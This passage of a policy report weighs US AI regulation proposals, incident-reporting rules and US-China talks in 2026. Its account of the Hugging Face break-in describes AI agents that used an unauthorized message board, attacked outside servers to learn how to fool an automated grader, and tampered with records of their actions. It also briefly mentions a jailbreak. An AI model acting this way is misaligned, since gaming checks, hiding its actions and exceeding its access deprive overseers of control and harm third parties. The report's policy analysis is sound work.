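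Six months could be enough for a smaller task, such as a first report only on which emergency powers the government has and which it lacks. Baird treats this question as urgent, and lawyers can answer it largely from existing statutes. Congress could also require the commission to deliver the text of a bill along with its advice, as it has done before, so that committees would have a draft to start from. Neither measure would produce a full plan for regulating AI by spring.

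### Avoiding the need for a law

A private panel avoids most of these delays. A foundation can choose the members, pay the staff and begin within weeks, and no president can veto it. The Markle task force that Baird co-chaired was one such panel. But a private panel has no subpoena power and no legal claim to information from agencies. Its sponsor also picks the members, so if AI companies paid for it, the public would have good reason to doubt its advice about them.

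Congress can also use arrangements between a private panel and a formal commission. According to the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. Institute of Peace, which Congress funds, set up the Iraq Study Group, and Congress then provided money and informally arranged the choice of its chairs. In June 1995 the Senate Finance Committee created an advisory commission on the Consumer Price Index by itself. This needed neither a House vote nor the president's signature, because committees have a general power to hire temporary consultants. An incoming committee chair could do the same for AI in January. But the price index commission took until December 1996 to finish, so avoiding legislation removes only one source of delay.

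### Who should sit on the AI Commission

Baird wants committee leaders to serve on the commission. They would later have to turn its recommendations into bills, and a chair who has helped negotiate a compromise has a reason to defend it. Committee leaders also know what their colleagues might accept.

Members of Congress who serve on a commission already have full-time jobs, and they tend to protect their committees' authority. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee on AI in November to protect that authority. Elected members may also avoid unpopular proposals that a retired official could make without fear of losing a seat.

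The commission's size is another difficulty. Including each party's leader on one technology, one commerce and one national security committee in both chambers would mean 12 lawmakers, before adding all the outsiders on Baird's list. Commissions have had as many as 33 members, but large ones are harder to coordinate, which is a serious drawback for a panel with six months. Four lawmakers, as in the Warner–Rounds bill, would be more workable, but most of the relevant committees would then have no leader on the commission.

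AI developers would bring knowledge that the government cannot easily get elsewhere. They could tell the other members whether a proposed test is technically possible or what an embedded reviewer would need to see. But they would also be voting on their own legal duties. One developer could not speak for the whole industry, because the companies' own plans for regulation differ so much. A smaller rival without a seat might reasonably suspect that the developers with seats were writing rules to suit themselves.

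The Warner–Rounds bill bars party leaders from appointing anyone who has "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Read literally, this would exclude an executive who owns shares in an AI company, and perhaps a lawmaker with large holdings of technology stocks. Baird could not copy this rule and still seat the developers she wants. She could instead give them non-voting places, as the bill does for the four deputy secretaries, or the commission could hear them as witnesses, under oath if necessary.

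Congress would have to write an ethics rule for the commission into the law, because existing ones might not apply. The main federal conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances. According to Straus, a commission may count as part of the legislative branch if members of Congress appoint most of its members. The statute probably would not cover it then. The law should also deal with gifts. The Warner–Rounds commission could not take money from outsiders, but it could accept donated property and services. On an AI commission, the same provision would let a company donate computing power or its engineers' time.

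The rules on openness also depend on who appoints the members and who receives the report. The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets rules for many panels that advise the executive branch, often requiring public meetings, and the Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from executive agencies. A commission that party leaders appoint and that reports to Congress would probably fall outside both laws. But it is not always obvious whether a commission is covered, as an open-records lawsuit against an earlier federal commission on AI showed.

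The Warner–Rounds bill removes the doubt by exempting its commission from both acts. Some secrecy would be reasonable for Baird's commission too, because members will bargain more freely in private and details of AI systems' weaknesses could help an attacker. Congress has exempted other commissions from the advisory committee act but still required them to hold public hearings or publish their reports. If AI companies had seats, the law should also require their representatives to disclose their financial interests, so that readers of the report could judge whose interests might lie behind its advice.

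## Government capacity and company duties

Baird's first two questions for the AI Commission concern the government's role and capabilities, and the duties of companies that develop or deploy AI. Members of Congress have already proposed answers. By December 4, 2026, they had put forward three proposals that would each create a regulator able to block a dangerous model, but none had become law.

### CAISI and its missing powers

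CAISI, which tests frontier models for the government and works on voluntary standards, has a weak legal footing. Congress has never passed a law authorizing it, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Biden administration set it up under a 2023 executive order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name in June 2025.

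An administration can easily close an office that has no such law behind it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks, also rested on an executive order. The Trump administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telephone networks. CAISI also depends on the companies' goodwill, because no federal law requires a developer to let it test a model.

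Baird points out that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is not a regulator, because companies decide for themselves whether to follow the standards it helps them agree on. One advantage is that a company may discuss a model's faults more freely with a standards body than with an agency that could punish it. If Congress turned NIST into a regulator, companies might be less candid with it.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4, offered a way around the problem. It would have moved CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of new reporting rules and of the private organizations that check companies' safety practices. LawAI, a legal research group, called this role "quasi-regulatory". The draft would also have authorized, but not provided, $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal year 2027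 through 2029.

The Institute for Progress asks for slightly less, at least $84 million a year, and wants CAISI to advise senior officials and AI companies directly (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*).

Either sum is small compared with what the industry spends. Anthropic has proposed federal rules for companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Even with $100 million, CAISI would have less than a tenth of the AI research budget of any company above the $1 billion threshold.

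A bigger budget would not immediately give CAISI good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's plan for a federal law and found that the plan's most important requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress ordered audits before anyone had agreed on the methods, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a regulator would have no good way to choose between them. Baird wants the commission to say what capacity the government needs and how fast the government can build it. Congress needs that estimate to decide when a legal duty should take effect.

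### Emergency action in June 2026

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that, without a new law, asked frontier developers to submit their models for government review up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners". Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, although it was formally voluntary.

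The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for assessing the models. It did not assign CAISI to lead the work. It expressly ruled out using the review as a mandatory license for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

About two weeks later the administration turned to compulsion, imposing export controls on two related Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, but Amodei had refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify such a broad step.

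Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, but Anthropic said it could not identify foreign users, or its own foreign employees, in real time, so it removed public access to both models worldwide. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, along with federal agencies and national laboratories, use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls completely but reserved the right to reconsider.

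Late that month OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organizations. It had not planned the restriction but made it at the White House's request.

The government can therefore force a leading model off the market under existing law, at least until a court rules otherwise. One legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued over the harm to its developers in Canada. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for the legal basis. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter, but Trahan made much the same complaint from Congress.

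Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger. The worldwide shutdown was a side effect of Anthropic's inability to separate American users from foreign ones, and a company that could do so might have kept serving Americans. Limits on foreign access would have done little to stop the Hugging Face break-in a month later, because it began inside OpenAI.

### Orders to halt a model

Several bills would replace this improvisation with stated grounds for stopping a model. Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. WLRN reported that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could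 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

An order under the July version could last 45 days provisionally and 90 days once final, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. It could cover a company's internal use of a model, which export controls only partly cover. The bill also made these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. This would have prevented an administration from using export controls for that purpose, as the administration did in June.

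Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, using the same threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. But under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from the kind of treatment Anthropic objected to in June. It would also delay action, which matters a good deal if agents are already spreading across the internet.

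Both thresholds include possible harm, so officials could act before anyone dies. They might still struggle to prove their case. Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed so far have not caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. The government would have to use a small incident to argue that a very large one could happen.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Reps. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would give the emergency power to a different department, Homeland Security. The department would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. After an incident, it could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and companies that defied the order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

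Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in involved an unreleased model and began during a test.

### What developers would owe

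Besides emergency orders to halt a model, the bills set duties that would apply all the time. Three proposals matter most for these duties. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. Senator Adam Schiff (D-California) introduced the MONITOR Act. Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly on who evaluates the models and whether a company needs permission in advance.

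#### Audits

The FRONTIER Act relies on private organizations to check AI developers. The July version's lowest tier covered every developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Those companies would publish information about their models and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger ones would also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, roughly five companies, would have to retain an "independent verification organization" to assess them continuously.

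A new under secretary of commerce would license these organizations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, expects them to avoid biased or careless work because the government could revoke their licenses for it. It also expects competition to help, since developers would avoid a checker known to be slow or incompetent.

Developers might avoid a strict checker for the same reason. Companies would choose among competing checkers, and a reputation for finding serious problems could lose a checker business. The threat of losing a license counters this incentive only if officials can recognize careless work. That takes government experts who understand the tests, so private audits reduce but don't eliminate the need for a well-staffed CAISI. The July bill appropriated no money for the under secretary's office.

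#### Embedded reviewers

Baird wants reviewers embedded in AI companies immediately. They could examine a model before the company uses it, whereas audits mostly look back at what a company has done. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Amodei's November outline for legislation also calls for embedded evaluators, with "employee-like access". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could extend them to every company.

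Baird's phrase "embedded independent reviewers" leaves open who would employ them. Schiff's MONITOR Act, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act would put the government's own evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Testing before internal deployment is important because long before a company releases a model to the public, it can use that model to build the next one.

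Using government evaluators would answer the objection that companies should not choose their own examiners. It would also be the most demanding option for the government, which would have to recruit a team for each company at government salaries. Rep. Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

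#### Licensing and review before release

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Rep. Mike Lawler (R-New York) on November 10, would send covered models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

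The MONITOR Act goes further and requires approval before any advanced model is released. Under such a law, a short-staffed regulator would hold up every release unless the law set a deadline, whereas under Gottheimer's bill a short-staffed NSA would let models through unexamined. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which makes sense if one bad release could be catastrophic, but it also means that a shortage of government experts hurts companies whose models are harmless.

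Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI support that view, even though the executive order includes a disclaimer that it creates no license. Schiff's bill would at least put the requirement into a law that companies could read and challenge.

Other proposals would license the company instead of the model, or stop development. Rep. Pramila Jayapal (D-Washington) has published a framework that would require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to seek a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced bills in September to ban superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause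 and superintelligence ban*, Casar's version would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

#### Liability and limits on speed

The SAFE AI Act has two features that the other main proposals lack or treat more lightly. One is that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party, and under this rule OpenAI could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody had told its agents to attack. Liability does not require a large team of inspectors, and it gives companies a reason to look for dangers the regulator has not thought of.

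The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues conclude would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act takes a milder approach to the same danger. Lau and colleagues reported that it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

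Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. If the president signed it on January 15, 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably have replaced the best human researchers by then. The delay is easier to defend if the regulator first has to hire evaluators and develop tests. But unless Congress shortened it, the delay also weakens the argument that passing this bill would be much quicker in practice than waiting for a commission's first report.

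#### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already impose some duties on transparency and incident reporting, and LawAI compares the June draft's rules to theirs. That draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. The July FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

Trahan's revision overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The MONITOR and SAFE AI acts also leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs said, "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

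Trahan may have lost her main Republican partner, Obernolte, over this change. He has not signed on to the revision, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Anthropic's draft would still override some state laws, so preemption remains a possible bargaining point with both Republicans and the industry.

#### Businesses that deploy AI

Baird asks about deployers as well as developers, but the bills cover deployers in much less detail. A hospital that uses a chatbot built on another company's model, for example, is a deployer. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that companies which only use others' AI tools would have the lightest requirements under the FRONTIER Act. The June draft left the use of AI largely to the states and to general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

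That may be sensible for a chatbot, but it is less so for agents, whose behavior depends partly on what the deployer lets them do. If a business gives an agent the passwords to its payment system and the agent misuses them, both the developer and the business may have been careless. Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act would address the deployer's side by having NIST write guidelines for organizations on tracking agents and monitoring what they do. NIST guidelines would not by themselves bind anyone.

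### The White House accord

While Congress drafted bills, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29. The accord deals largely with voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves room for later regulation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

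On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the promises. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The main proposals and the accord differ as follows:

| Instrument | Who checks the company | What the government could do |
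|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Block a dangerous model; no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards, block release, limit the growth of capabilities |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Rely on voluntary compliance |

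The accord's great advantage is speed. Its auditors should be in place before the next Congress meets, while most of the SAFE AI Act would need a year and a half after passage. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start without common standards. If an auditor finds something alarming, the accord itself gives no one the legal power to make the company fix it.

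Sacks argues that companies can slow down without permission, and the accord shows that six rivals will at least promise to accept similar checks. They may not keep those promises when a check delays a profitable model. Congress could make the promises more reliable by requiring companies to keep them and to give auditors' findings to the regulator.

### What remains for a commission

These proposals answer much of Baird's first two questions. The sponsors of all three main bills agree that the Commerce Department should house the regulator, that someone outside the company should examine frontier models, and that the government needs the power to block them. The industry has accepted outside auditors in the accord, and Anthropic accepts the power to block, though it disagrees with some lawmakers about how hard that power should be to use. A commission would add little if it spent six months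 reaching the same outline.

Lawmakers could bargain over several of the remaining disputes in an ordinary bill. Members who distrust private auditors will prefer the SAFE AI Act, and those who distrust a large federal inspectorate will prefer something closer to the FRONTIER Act. A commission might find a compromise, such as private auditors for most tests and government evaluators for those involving classified information, but it has no special authority to decide between these preferences.

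The commission could do more about the division of work between agencies. Different bills would give the commerce secretary, Homeland Security and the NSA each some power over models, and the bills have gone to different committees. The FRONTIER Act is with Energy and Commerce in the House, the Kill Switch Act with Homeland Security, and Gottheimer's review bill with both Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. Each committee has reason to favor the agency it oversees. If Congress passed two of these bills without reconciling them, a company could face separate emergency orders from two departments about the same model. The committee leaders Baird wants on her commission would have to compare the plans.

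With access to Commerce Department records, the commission could also establish what the June episode left unclear: which legal authority officials relied on, who set the conditions for Anthropic's return, and what the government could have done about a dangerous model that never left the company's own computers. It could determine how many evaluators CAISI would need to work inside six companies at once, how many of them would need clearances, and which tests are reliable enough to justify blocking a release. The answers would help Congress choose a realistic starting date for any of the three bills.

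The largest gap in the bills concerns deployers. A commission could propose how to divide responsibility when a developer's model and a customer's instructions both contribute to harm. Hospitals, banks and insurers know things about this subject that AI developers do not. They could serve on the commission, since Baird wants its members to include private companies that do not develop AI.

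## Information sharing and agreements with other countries

Baird's third question is about how regulators would find out that a model is dangerous, which they must do before they can block it. Her fourth is about alliances with other countries. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of the existing channels for informing officials. American officials learned of it from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI's announcement, and apparently no American law required OpenAI to tell them.

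### Who learned what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report, which Forlini (2026) summarized in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The first two come from an August talk by OpenAI staff, which Fortune (2026) covered.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 7 | The events behind the breach begin during an internal test of an unreleased model |
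| July 9 | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
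| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |

Hugging Face called in law enforcement without knowing whose agent had breached its systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing only after the FBI had heard about the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

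A reporting law would not have helped in the 11 days between the break-in and OpenAI's discovery, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Such a law works only if companies also monitor their models well. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report described warning signs from weeks before the break-in, and the company admitted that some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

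The outside report came from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, whose researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said the agents wanted the test's answers, but the agents could already produce answers.

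That correction took more than a month and depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. The researchers did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behavior, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

House members asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by August 24, and the company provided some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1. He asked why the company had kept testing after seeing signs of "rogue AI activity" and requested a list of every earlier case in which its agents had compromised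 a test environment or an outside system.

Hawley complained that the outside researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. He also accused OpenAI of knowingly letting the tests continue. The outside report does not establish this, and a warning sign that looks obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious at the time. OpenAI's internal records could show whether the accusation is true.

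Senator Chris Van Hollen (D-Maryland) made a broader request, asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told the senators that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Because the senators had sent letters rather than subpoenas, OpenAI could largely decide how much more to share.

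### From developers to government

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and their laws define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the break-in may not have counted as one. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

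When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August the outside researchers found that the agents had tampered with records of their actions. That strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, though the law would still require proof of increased catastrophic risk. Regulators would have needed a report to learn about the tampering, which was part of what would have made a report mandatory.

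California officials concluded that the state had no right to a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the governor's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

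California has one channel that does not depend on an incident. Large developers must periodically send the emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Internal use is the right subject, since the main model in the July attack was an internal one. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less if a law requires it to share its assessments without setting a minimum standard for them.

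At the federal level, developers share information voluntarily, mainly through CAISI's testing and the reviews under Trump's June executive order. Some bills in Congress would add a federal duty to report incidents.

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the law required OpenAI to do so but may not cover future incidents.

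One reason for doubt is that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out this gap. It adds that the EU's code of practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to people, property or the environment, but has no obvious deadline for unintended model behavior that causes no measurable damage.

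Companies have used the European channel unevenly. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki but no formal report about a separate incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In October the AI Office demanded more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organizations, because it considered the information they had volunteered insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that lawyers dispute whether the act covers accidents in testing before a model's release. A Commission official argued that the act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

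Congress could avoid much of this dispute by explicitly covering internal models and by not making harm or deception a condition for reporting. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what officials believe about the risk, such as a model showing an unexpected ability or a safeguard failing. A company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and a full report later. Arnold and Llerena would also give agencies the power to investigate, since officials often cannot know in advance which details they will need.

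### Between agencies, and between states and Washington

Several parts of the federal government had reason to care about the July incident. The FBI investigates computer crime, CAISI tests models, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps organizations defend their networks. In his June order, Trump told the Treasury, the Defense Department and CISA's parent department to work with industry and the operators of critical infrastructure to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to Lau and colleagues. Participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary.

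A clearinghouse like this is well suited to warning a hospital about a flaw in its software, but it would be less useful for a report that a model had deceived its developer without attacking anybody. CAISI would want that report, and so would intelligence agencies if the model had helped build its successor. Congress would have to decide which office receives such reports first and which others that office must then inform.

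State laws also complicate sharing information with the federal government. California's law lets officials pass on reports but tells them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to the text on CounselStack. Some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of internal use, and Arnold and Llerena worry that useful findings could stay in an office in Illinois. A state agency with few AI specialists could then hold a warning that only federal experts would recognize as serious.

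### Between the United States and its allies

OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An accident at an American company had reached a close ally's systems, and the ally would have wanted to know quickly whether it was under attack and by whom.

Cooperation between national AI institutes has focused on research and testing. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing models. That November, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco, with ten founding members that included Japan, Canada and the EU but not China. Shared tests help governments compare results but do not give an ally the right to be told about an accident.

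Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have made confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision, since the EU's AI Office will receive reports that could help protect Americans. American officials might then learn about an American company's accident from European authorities, but the United States would have little to offer in return until it could require reports of its own. Arnold and Llerena also recommend drawing on the British institute's expertise.

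### Why companies and agencies hold back

Baird takes her model from the Markle task force, which urged intelligence agencies to replace "need to know" with "need to share". Those agencies all belonged to one government, and a president could order them to cooperate. But AI developers are competing private companies with several good reasons not to share information.

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern in sharing incident reports. A useful report may describe how a company trains an unreleased model, how it tests it and where its defenses are weak. California exempts incident reports from its public records law for this reason. The exemption protects a company from journalists and rivals who request documents, but not from a leak or from an official who later takes a job with a competitor.

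Companies also withhold information from the public for fear of helping rivals, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment showed. Readers cannot easily tell whether such a redaction protects the public from faster AI development or the company from embarrassment. Cleared government evaluators could see the full evidence and judge for themselves.

Legal liability also discourages candor. Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a company in OpenAI's position would still expect its lawyers to advise it to say as little as possible. The European Commission tries to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Congress could go further and bar reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits, while still letting victims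 sue on other evidence. Without a rule like this, the liability that the SAFE AI Act would impose might make companies more secretive as well as more careful.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports and remove their names. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a reader could often still guess which company a report described.

As long as most reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most also receive the most criticism. Arnold and Llerena consider this a reason to make reporting mandatory. Disclosure can still help competitors. After the July incident, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. Hardwareluxx thinks the incident probably prompted the search. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

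Secrecy also keeps information from leaving the federal government. The assessments under the June order are classified, which lets agencies use intelligence about foreign threats but prevents state officials and most outside researchers from seeing the results. People outside government, working from public facts, produced much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Officials could classify the details of a vulnerability and still disclose that a safeguard failed.

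### Talks with China

Baird asks about "alliances", but the only country she names is China, a rival. She thinks agreements with China are possible because it has "its own reasons" for avoiding unconstrained AI and a loss of human control.

The United States and China were already holding talks when Baird wrote. Hindustan Times reported that on September 9 Van Hollen had called for an urgent dialogue with China on safety guardrails and testing. Economic officials from the two countries then met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on September 25, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)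 quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

The two presidents described the aim differently. Xi spoke of a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

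By November the American agenda had become more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi planned to develop the incident channel further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. In the days before the summit, outside observers were still asking what would count as an "incident" and who would answer in each country.

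#### The case for an agreement

An agreement could serve both governments even if neither trusts the other. If American AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The July incident illustrates this danger, because for several days even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

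Neither the United States nor China benefits from agents that its own developers cannot control, and Chinese companies will presumably have accidents too. China also has some experience with incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made it mandatory for general-purpose AI. A hotline could therefore connect the Chinese government, which can order its companies to report incidents, with the US government, which relies mostly on voluntary reports.

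#### The case against

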